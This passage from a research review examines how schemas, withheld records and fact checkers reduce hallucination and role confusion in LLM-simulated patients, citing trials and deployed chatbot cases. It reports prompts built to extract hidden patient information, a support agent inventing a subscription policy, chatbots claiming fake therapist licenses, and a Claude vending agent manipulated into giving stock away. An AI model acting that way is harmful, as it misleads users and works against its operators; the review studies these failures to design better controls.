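Haut and colleagues built the 2025 version of SOPHIE as a hybrid of a schema and a language model, to keep the control that a script gives without its repetitive replies. At each turn, a classifier checks what the doctor says for the three skills that the training covers: showing empathy, being explicit and empowering the patient. The classifier combines hand-written rules with a small neural network, and counts a skill as present if either one detects it. The schema-based part uses the result to determine where the conversation stands and passes a suggested reply to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model, which produces SOPHIE's response.

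When the doctor says something outside the schema, GPT-3.5 answers directly, whereas the scripted SOPHIE would have asked for a rephrasing or used a default line. The safeguard therefore doesn't apply to these questions, which are also the ones the written case is least likely to cover. This may happen often, since the scripted system found no gist clause in 41% of its pilot turns, though the new classifier works differently and could have a much lower rate.

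The schema's suggestion does not guarantee a safe reply either, because a language model can add to it or, as Kane found with Eta, answer as the doctor. Haut and colleagues say they added the schema partly because language models tend to hallucinate, but they did not measure whether it helped.

The researchers did test whether practice with SOPHIE improves communication, in a randomized trial between June and December 2024. The 51 participants were students and practitioners in medicine, nursing and related professions. Each had a conversation with a human standardized patient, half an hour or less of training, and then a second conversation. For the training, 26 randomly assigned participants had three short sessions with SOPHIE, each followed by automated feedback, and the other 25 read a paper on the same skills. The standardized patient and four outside reviewers rated every conversation,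 and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

The overall score rose by 0.15 in the SOPHIE group, from 0.52 to 0.67, and by 0.06 in the reading group, from 0.59 to 0.65. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). But the SOPHIE group started lower and finished only slightly higher, so part of its larger gain may reflect the tendency of low scores to rise on a second test. For empowerment, the one skill on which the groups had differed significantly at the start, Haut and colleagues repeated the analysis with participants whose starting scores overlapped. The SOPHIE group still had a larger gain, 0.16 against 0.08 in the reading group, though its advantage was smaller than before.

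The trial is reasonable evidence that half an hour with SOPHIE teaches more than half an hour of reading. It is not evidence for the schema, because the reading group had no simulated patient. To test the schema, the trial would have needed a third group that practiced with GPT-3.5 alone, using the same case and feedback. The feedback may account for much of the benefit. Participants rated it 4.7 out of 5 and the virtual human's realism 3.4, and some complained of robotic lines such as "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions."

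### Tracking the patient's state

Two newer projects did compare a controlled patient with an uncontrolled one. In *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026), the program detects the trainee's behavior and updates a hidden measure of the patient's willingness to talk before the model writes each reply. In an evaluation with twenty clinicians and trainees, the patient with this measure disclosed steadily more as the conversation went on, while the level of disclosure stayed about the same for a patient with the same language model and personality but only a prompt.

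*EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations like SOPHIE's, in which a doctor tells a patient with advanced cancer about the prognosis. Before each reply, a second model estimates how upset and how composed the patient is and sets targets for the next line. The paper compares this design with an ordinary prompted patient and with one whose prompt also described typical reactions to bad news. With GPT-4o-mini as the patient, a model judge's average score for shock was 2.45 for the ordinary patient, 3.03 with the longer prompt and 3.70 with the turn-by-turn targets. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the longer prompt scored slightly higher than the targets, 4.37 against 4.22. The scale runs from "absent" to "strongly present", so a higher score means more shock, which is not always more realistic.

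Both comparisons support the idea that a schema gives control over how a conversation develops, which seemed to be its main contribution in the scripted SOPHIE. They measured disclosure and emotion, but not whether the controlled patients kept to their role or their facts any better, and a patient can become more distressed as planned while still describing a treatment she never had.

### Withholding what the patient should not say

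A simpler control limits what the model can access. In *ClinVerse*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated clinic from 150,000 cases in hospital records and tested two controls separately and together. The first gives the patient model only what a patient could report, such as symptoms and medical history, and keeps the diagnosis and test results in a separate component. The second, a self-check, compares each reply with what the patient may know and with the evidence in the case, and revises or rejects improper disclosures.

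The researchers put questions to the patient that tried to get past these limits:

| Version | Improper disclosure | Disclosure about tests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, no self-check | 47.2% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
| Divided record, no self-check | 36.8% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| Whole record, self-check | 25.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Divided record, self-check | 5.7% | 13.5% | 84.7% |

This test is the closest any of these projects comes to an experiment on role confusion, because only the doctor should announce a diagnosis that the patient has not yet heard. It did not check for the other kind of role confusion, in which the patient asks the doctor about symptoms or proposes treatment.

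The two controls achieved far more together than their separate effects would suggest. If each had removed the same share of disclosures regardless of the other, the combination would have left

36.8% × (25.5 / 47.2) ≈ 20%

improper disclosure and, by the same calculation, about 51% disclosure about tests. The actual figures were 5.7% and 13.5%. A likely reason is that the self-check needs a boundary to enforce. When the patient model has the whole record, a test result looks like something the patient is entitled to know.

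The 66% in the second row is surprising, because a model cannot leak test results it has never received. Some of the results may have appeared in the medical history. But the model may also have made some up, in which case dividing the record partly replaced leaked results with invented ones. That would also help explain why the self-check made so much difference once the record was divided.

Information can also reach the simulated patient through other parts of a system. *CandorMD* (2026) describes a program for practicing how to tell a patient about a medical error. One model evaluates the doctor, and its evaluation helps guide the simulated patient's next reply. This model is given more information about the case than the patient would have. To keep the doctor's knowledge out of the reply, the program first reduces the evaluation to keywords without sensitive details.

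Other simulators handle each question separately. In *DIPSY*, the program tries to match the doctor's question to an item in the hidden profile before the patient replies. Each item has a prewritten description of how this patient would express it without clinical terms. If no item matches, the model must say that the patient is unsure or does not have the problem. Denying the problem carries some risk. If the profile doesn't mention panic attacks, the patient might still have them, so nothing in the case supports a firm denial.

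*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* describes the most elaborate of these designs. Each hidden fact in the patient's profile has a trust threshold and an opening condition, and the language model receives the fact only after both are met. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when the clinician is dismissive. A learning algorithm also chooses the patient's behavior from 672 combinations of feeling, attitude to the clinician, kind of reply and strength. The project is still in progress and reports no results.

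Withholding a fact from the model prevents it from revealing that fact but can create a contradiction. Suppose the hidden fact is that the patient has stopped taking his medication. If the psychiatrist asks about it before the program releases that fact, the simulated patient may say he takes it every morning, then later say he stopped in June. Real patients do lie about this, so a trainee might find the contradiction realistic, but the model didn't produce it deliberately and may not react as a patient caught lying would. The builder could avoid the problem by also giving the model an evasive answer to use until each fact is released.

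The state-aware design guards against a patient forgetting her own answers. The model receives the last 12 exchanges and a summary of what the patient has said, including details that were not in the profile. If she invents two sons, the summary should prevent her from denying them later, but every reply after that also treats the invention as true.

### Memory, required evidence and checks against the record

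*MentalHospital* has a rule against speaking as the doctor, and it also controls the facts the model uses. A *memory skill* divides the case into topics and retrieves the relevant one when the psychiatrist asks for details. A *presentation skill* describes how this patient looks, sounds and behaves. Each reply must also quote, word for word, the case entries the model used, so that a reviewer can trace the reply back to them.

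To find out what the two skills contribute, the researchers put 12 questions to each of 20 simulated patients, which gave 240 replies for every version. Some questions were open, some asked for particular details, and some contained a false assumption that the patient should have resisted. A group of language models compared the replies with the records, and clinicians rated realism from 1 to 5:

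| Version | Expected facts recalled | Stated facts with support | Hallucination rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the prompt | 72.4% | 86.1% | 7.80% | 2.12 |
| Presentation skill only | 72.4% | 85.7% | 9.04% | 4.12 |
| Memory skill only | 84.8% | 91.6% | 4.52% | 3.55 |
| Both skills | 88.9% | 93.3% | 3.08% | 4.17 |

The memory skill seems to help with facts, while the presentation skill mostly makes the patient more lifelike. If the hallucination rate is a share of replies, the full version hallucinated in about 7 of 240 replies and the simplest version in about 19. That difference is probably real, though 20 patients is a small sample. The rate rose from 7.80% to 9.04% with the presentation skill, but that is a difference of about three replies and could easily be chance. Even in the full version, 6.7% of the clinical facts patients stated were unsupported by the record,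 so the hallucination rate of 3.08% must use a different unit or a stricter definition.

The ablation did not count replies in which the patient spoke as the psychiatrist, so it does not show whether the role rule works. It also did not isolate the effect of the required evidence. Testing a version with both skills but no copied entries would show whether making the model cite its sources prevents errors or only makes them easier to trace.

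*VeriSim* has the clearest test of checking a reply after the model writes it. A language model breaks the patient model's reply into separate medical claims. The program searches a medical vocabulary for the five entries closest to each claim, and the language model compares the claim with those entries and the patient's record. If any claim is unsupported, the patient model writes a new reply, at most twice.

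The checker needs the vocabulary because patients and records use different words. A man with high blood pressure and no diabetes might say he takes his "blood pressure pill", while his record lists the drug by name. A program that looked for identical words would reject this. The checker has to accept it but reject "diabetes pill", which is an invented medicine. The vocabulary makes this possible by linking drugs to their classes and to the conditions they treat.

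Across 2,100 conversations, a model judge found hallucinations in 24.2% without a check, 17.8% when the checker had only a prompt, and 6.7% with the full check. (The paper calls the first figure a share of responses, but the human reviewers who confirmed the third counted conversations.) Realism fell slightly, from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5. The same Llama model wrote and checked the replies, and replacing it with a Qwen model for both tasks gave almost the same result, 7.1%. So most of the improvement came from what the checker could consult, not from the instruction to check.

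The checker found 90% of the fabrications in a separate test of 200 claims. If each affected conversation had contained one fabrication, that detection rate would have reduced the share of affected conversations from 24.2% to about 2.4%. The actual share was almost three times as high. Some conversations probably contained several fabrications, which gave the checker more chances to miss one, and some rewritten replies may have introduced new ones.

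Playing a difficult patient also makes errors more likely. In *VeriSim*, 99.6% of the simulated patients' facts stayed true to the record when the patients had no problems such as forgetfulness or anxiety, compared with 93.3% when they had two such problems at a fairly severe level. A model that has to sound confused about when a pain began can easily get the location of the pain wrong too.

### Flow-constrained systems for practical tasks

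Builders of booking and customer service systems have tested schemas, mostly slot schemas, for longer. The standard dataset is Schema-Guided Dialogue, which Rastogi and colleagues released with their 2019 paper. It has more than 16,000 conversations, and its test portion includes services missing from the training portion, so a system has to read an unfamiliar service's schema and fill in the slots as the conversation proceeds. Under the usual scoring method, a turn is correct only if every slot is right.

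SGD-X, a follow-up from 2021, tests whether such systems depend on a schema's exact wording. It rewords every schema in five ways, so that a slot called "city" might become "location", but keeps the conversations the same. Two of the leading systems of the time became less accurate with the reworded schemas. This suggests that a neural network that reads a schema as text does not follow it as strictly as a computer follows a program. Eta, by contrast, executes its schemas, so changing the plain-English label of an episode would not change what SOPHIE does next.

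*FlowAgent* (2025) draws the same distinction for newer systems. In a rule-based system, a program moves through a graph of conversation states and calls the language model only at particular points. Such a system follows the plan well but handles unexpected situations badly. In a prompt-based system, the model receives the plan as text and manages the conversation itself, so it handles unexpected situations better but follows the plan less closely. *FlowAgent* proposes a compromise in which the plan is written partly in ordinary language and partly in code, and the program monitors and limits the model's decisions.

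*CoDial* (2025) turns a designer's flowchart into code that guides the conversation. When a user says something that matches nothing in the flowchart, CoDial leaves the next step to the language model. The 2025 version of SOPHIE has the same gap. The gap may be less dangerous in a booking system, where the model can usually steer the customer back to the task, than in a medical conversation, where an unexpected question deserves an answer.

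Fine-tuning can also teach models to follow flowcharts more accurately. *PFDial* (2025) converts 440 flowcharts into 12,705 short training examples in Chinese. After fine-tuning, a model with half a billion parameters exceeded 90% accuracy, and one with 8 billion beat GPT-4o by 11% on average. These results are impressive for small models, but if each step independently had a 90% chance of being correct, a model would complete ten steps without an error only 35% of the time. A program that executes the flowchart would avoid these errors, provided it interprets the user correctly.

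*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) describes a stricter design for telephone debt-collection agents, in which the model again has no control over wording and can only choose from a catalogue of approved entries. As with the scripted SOPHIE, this prevents invented wording, such as a threat to the debtor, but the model can still choose an approved entry at the wrong point. For example, it could ask for payment before giving a notice that the law requires first.

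Like Mehri and Eskenazi's tests, these results have little bearing on role confusion, especially since a booking agent's role is close to the one a chat model learns in post-training. They are more relevant to invented content, because in some designs a program supplies the facts instead of the model. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes one that divides each turn into stages. The language model first extracts what the user wants, and the program looks this up in a database. The model then chooses an action and writes a reply with blanks, roughly "[name] is at [address]", which the program fills in. The model has no opportunity to invent the address, but if it recorded "south" when the user asked for somewhere in the north, the reply will give the correct address of a restaurant in the wrong area.

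### What each kind of check catches

The restaurant example shows that a reply can pass a check and still be wrong. Simple checks are common in simulated patients too. Voigt, Sugamiya and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback*, built a simulated patient who can move as well as talk. The model returns each action as a structured command, which the program validates before the patient carries it out. If a student asks the patient to raise her left arm and the model returns a correctly formatted command for the right arm, a format check won't catch the error.

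The same thing can happen with facts. Suppose a case in *MentalHospital*'s format has the entry "Persistent poor sleep that began 2 years ago" and no physical illness or medication. The psychiatrist asks about sleep, and the model returns the following:

- Behavior: looks at the floor
- Words: "I haven't slept properly for two years, not since they changed my blood pressure tablets."
- Evidence used: "Persistent poor sleep that began 2 years ago"

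Every required field is there. The evidence is an exact copy of a real entry, it is relevant to the question, and it supports the first half of the sentence. The second half is invented, and it could mislead the trainee into blaming a drug that the patient does not take. Three kinds of check would treat this reply differently:

| Check | What it catches | What happens to the example |
|---|---|---|
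| Format check | Missing fields and output that the program can't read | Passes, because every field is present |
| Permitted-value check | Values that are not on an approved list, such as a case entry that doesn't exist | Passes, because the cited entry is real |
| Check against sources | Statements that the case does not support | Should fail, because the case has no tablets |

The check against sources can misjudge what the sentence means, which none of the other checks examine. It also checks only the statements it extracts. *VeriSim*'s checker discards everything that isn't medical. If the patient had said "not since my father died", that checker might have ignored the father's death, though an invented death in the family could matter a great deal in a psychiatric interview.

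All three checks could also pass a reply in the wrong role. Suppose the model keeps the same evidence but changes the words to "You haven't slept properly for two years, so I'd like to try you on something that will help." The fields are complete, the entry is real, and the only factual claim agrees with the case. Catching this error requires a separate check on who could have said the line, such as the classifier in Shuster and colleagues' study. Requiring the model to state its role before each reply reduced echoing in the bargaining study. This makes such a line less likely but would not detect it, since the model can write "patient" in the role field and then speak as the doctor.

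## What deployed systems show

Most hybrid patients are recent and have been tested with prepared questions or a few dozen users. Scripted patients have a longer record in medical schools, where students ask whatever occurs to them.

### Scripted patients in medical schools

Maicher, Danforth and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a Conversational Virtual Standardized Patient*, tested virtual patients built with ChatScript, a program that matches questions to hand-written patterns and returns prepared answers. Between 79% and 86% of the answers to medical students at Ohio State University were accurate, depending on the complexity of the case, the type of history and the student's skill. These rates are near or above the top of the 60% to 80% range that Kane and colleagues cited for earlier virtual patients. They are also well above SOPHIE's 49%, though SOPHIE was tested in a harder kind of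 conversation.

An accuracy figure alone does not show whether the patient gave a wrong answer or none. Danforth, in *Natural Language Dialogue Systems using AI and ML*, a set of slides on the Ohio State patients, separates the two, as do Campillos-Llanos, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons Learned from the Usability Evaluation of a Simulated Patient Dialogue System*, who built a patient in French:

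| System | Users | Right | Wrong | Not answered or not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State, typed, patterns only | 21 first-year students, 1,396 questions | 83% | 6.4% | 10% |
| French system, typed, rules only | 39 students, doctors and researchers, 131 conversations | 74.3% | 14.9% | 10.7% |
| Ohio State, spoken, patterns and a neural network (2018) | First-year students, about 200 conversations | 76.2% | 7% or more | 16.5% |

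The 21 students in the first row asked about 66 questions each, so a typical interview included about four wrong answers and seven questions without an answer.

The systems' tasks differed in difficulty. The students in the first row interviewed a patient with a simple case, while the French system played 35 patients from 18 medical specialties, and its accuracy ranged from 53.6% to 93.8% across them. Campillos-Llanos and colleagues also told users what kinds of questions the program could handle, and excluded 149 exchanges from the scoring because they fell outside its task. Stiff and colleagues included whole conversations in their trial of the man with back pain. Their combined system was right in 80% of turns, and its patterns alone would have been right in roughly 75% in the same conversations.

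They had also designed the case to suit the program. For example, the patient takes only one medicine, so when a student asks "How often do you take it?", "it" can only refer to that medicine. A real patient with five prescriptions would be much harder to script.

The French results give a rough estimate of how often a rule-based patient gives false replies. Campillos-Llanos and colleagues attribute 26.5% of the wrong replies to problems of faithfulness, and most of the others to breaks in the flow of the conversation. Wrong replies made up 14.9% of the total, so if "faithfulness" means agreement with the patient's record, about 3.9% of all replies misreported the case. Hand-written rules and templates produced all of these. The rate is no better than those for recent language-model patients, such as the 0.75% of replies that contradicted the profile in *Think Like a Doctor*, though the cases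 and definitions differ.

### How the errors looked to students

A system can misinterpret a question and still give an answer that sounds sensible. Stiff and colleagues give an example from a later test on questions students typed in the trial. A student summed up the complaints as back pain and frequent urination and asked, "Is that all?" The network matched this to a question about pain while urinating, for which the scripted answer is "I haven't had any pain like that". The student could easily take this as a denial of the back pain.

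Most misreadings did less damage. When a student suggested that the pain got worse with prolonged use, the network treated it as a question about whether the pain was improving. The patient answered that he didn't know and that it hurt all the time, which was relevant but didn't address the effect of activity. A student would probably notice this and ask again.

Prepared answers can also give students poor practice even when the program understands the question. Medical schools teach students to ask open questions because patients tend to say more in response, but this simulated patient replies that both parents are alive and well whether the student says "Tell me about your parents" or asks "Are your parents still alive?"

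Asking the student to rephrase helps if the problem is the wording, but often the script has no answer. One student asked the man with back pain about his biggest strengths, and no rewording would have produced an answer. The designers left out other questions deliberately. The patient can say whether he is married, but he can't answer "Have you ever been married?" because the two questions are hard to tell apart in all their possible wordings. The omitted question is reasonable, since a divorce can matter to a patient's health, and the student can't know that the script doesn't cover it.

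Reducing these requests made wrong answers more common. After the trial, Stiff and colleagues compared two new ways of choosing between the patterns, the network and a request to rephrase:

| Version | All errors | Wrong answers | Unnecessary requests to rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 20.1% | 14.4% | 5.7% |
| More accurate overall | 18.9% | 16.1% | 2.8% |

The second version is more accurate, but it also gives students more answers to questions they didn't ask. Stiff and colleagues still thought it more helpful than harmful, because most of the extra wrong answers were easy to recognize or made little difference.

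Speech made the task harder. Danforth notes that students speak in longer turns than they type and often ask several things at once, such as whether the patient is happy with his life, his job and his house. In the 2018 interviews, 80.8% of responses were acceptable when the speech recognizer transcribed the question exactly, and 53.8% when it produced gibberish.

In 2022, Maicher, Stiff and Scholl reported that the accuracy of the Ohio State patients had risen from about 75% in 2018 to about 90% in 2021, across interviews with 620 first-year students. They credited better algorithms and more training data. As in the earlier trial, the neural network only identified the student's question.

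### Language-model patients with students

By 2025, a patient simulated by a language model had done better still. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes 93 interviews in which 31 students asked 8,606 questions about a cough, frequent urination or abdominal pain. The simulated patient answered every question, and its answers agreed with the case script 98.6%, 99.0% and 97.9% of the time, respectively.

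Some of the advantage over scripted patients comes from answering questions that a pattern matcher would have missed. But the share of wrong answers was also lower, at 1% to 2%, compared with 6.4% for the typed Ohio State patient. The size of this gap is uncertain because the cases and markers were different. The students also asked many more questions, about 93 per interview, so a typical interview still contained one or two answers that departed from the script. In theory, a scripted patient cannot invent content, but that is of limited use to a student if the program often gives the wrong scripted answer.

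Some complaints about older systems persist with the newer technology. *User Acceptance of an AI-Powered Medical History–Taking Training System* (2026) collected suggestions from medical students, and 23 of 66 wanted the simulated patient to recognize the intent of questions better. One said that a question sometimes had to be phrased "very precisely". Another 17 mentioned inconsistencies within a conversation. For example, one student asked about the patient's condition three months earlier but did not repeat the date in the next question, so the patient described the current illness instead. In a transcript, this would seem to be a self-contradiction, but it came from a misunderstanding about which time the student meant.

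### Chatbots that described a policy that did not exist

Outside teaching, invented content can cost the user money. The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

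Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and was refused a refund. An airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that the correct information was available elsewhere on its site. The tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

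The decision doesn't establish that a language model hallucinated the answer, though people often cite the case as an example of that. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Both facts would fit a prewritten answer that was wrong or out of date. If an employee wrote the answer, the error was in the script, and following the script more strictly would have repeated it to more customers. Whether the reply was scripted or generated, comparing it with the airline's policy page could have caught the mistake.

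A similar case from 2025 involved Cursor, a tool for programmers. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Cursor's AI support agent, which answered customers under the name "Sam", told them that a login fault was normal under a policy of one device per subscription. Cursor had no such policy. Customers took the reply as an official statement, complained publicly and, by some reports, canceled their subscriptions. Wang and colleagues rely on an incident database for these details, so the evidence is weaker than a tribunal's findings. They also don't explain how the agent worked.

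Both cases show that a false statement about policy can do harm, and the tribunal's decision shows who may have to pay for it. Neither shows how often this happens, because nobody has published how many customers asked the same question and got a correct answer. Nor do they show whether a schema would have helped. In Sam's case, a program that allowed only approved statements about subscriptions would have blocked the invented policy, but it would also have needed an approved answer about the login fault.

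### The search for role confusion in incident records

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 published incidents involving AI agents into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. One kind, "unclear agent role", covers 88 incidents in which users may not have known they were talking to a machine or may have misjudged its authority. This category concerns what users believed, so it is not a count of role confusion. Sam belongs to it because customers thought a company representative was writing to them, but Sam never started talking like a customer, so its mistake was invented content. The same is true of chatbots on Meta's AI Studio that claimed to be licensed therapists and made up license numbers.

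Another kind, "accumulated behavioral drift", is somewhat closer. It covers 56 incidents in which an agent moved away from its intended role or from what the user wanted. One of these, in which ChatGPT addressed people by first names they had never given it, has nothing to do with swapping roles. A more relevant incident involved a Claude model running an office vending business, whose customers persuaded it over three weeks to give away stock and set prices to zero. It had started to serve the customers' interests over its own, much like the bargaining models that took on their partner's aims, but it was still acting as the shopkeeper, though a bad one.

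The incident counts can't be used as failure rates, as Wang and colleagues warn. They cover only incidents that reached two public databases, and the search also missed some of these. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones. The databases also lack design details, such as how much an agent did on its own and whether a person had to approve its actions, so they can't be used to compare systems with and without a schema.

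Role confusion is especially unlikely to appear in such records. If a simulated patient briefly talks like a doctor, it confuses the student and makes the lesson worse, but newspapers don't report it. Developers' own tests are a better source.

Chan, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered AI-Assisted Simulated Patient for Nursing Education*, describe their GPT-4o patient, which nursing students in Hong Kong used in tutorials to practice triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The first version went into use in February 2025. In internal testing, the developers found that this version sometimes drifted out of the patient's role and revealed information that only staff should have. They added example dialogues, explicit rules against leaving the role or inventing clinical details, and better handling of the conversation history. They also made the model's word choice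 less random and adjusted its safety filter. Students used the revised version in February 2026.

The developers compared the versions by giving each one 25 prompts in five separate sessions. Some prompts were ordinary questions, while others challenged the patient's role or tried to extract hidden information. Replies that did not fit the script fell from 78 of 125 (62.4%) to 21 of 125 (16.8%). These counts include factual errors as well as lapses of role, so they don't measure how often role confusion occurs in class. The developers made all the changes at once, so the test can't show which ones helped. But none of the changes was a plan for the conversation, so the improvement came without a dialogue schema.

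Results depend on the test questions as much as on the model. In an earlier trial with 50 questions about symptoms, history and other routine matters, Chan and colleagues rated 90% of GPT-4o's replies fully consistent with the script. Those questions alone would have given a developer little warning of the problems that the later prompts exposed.
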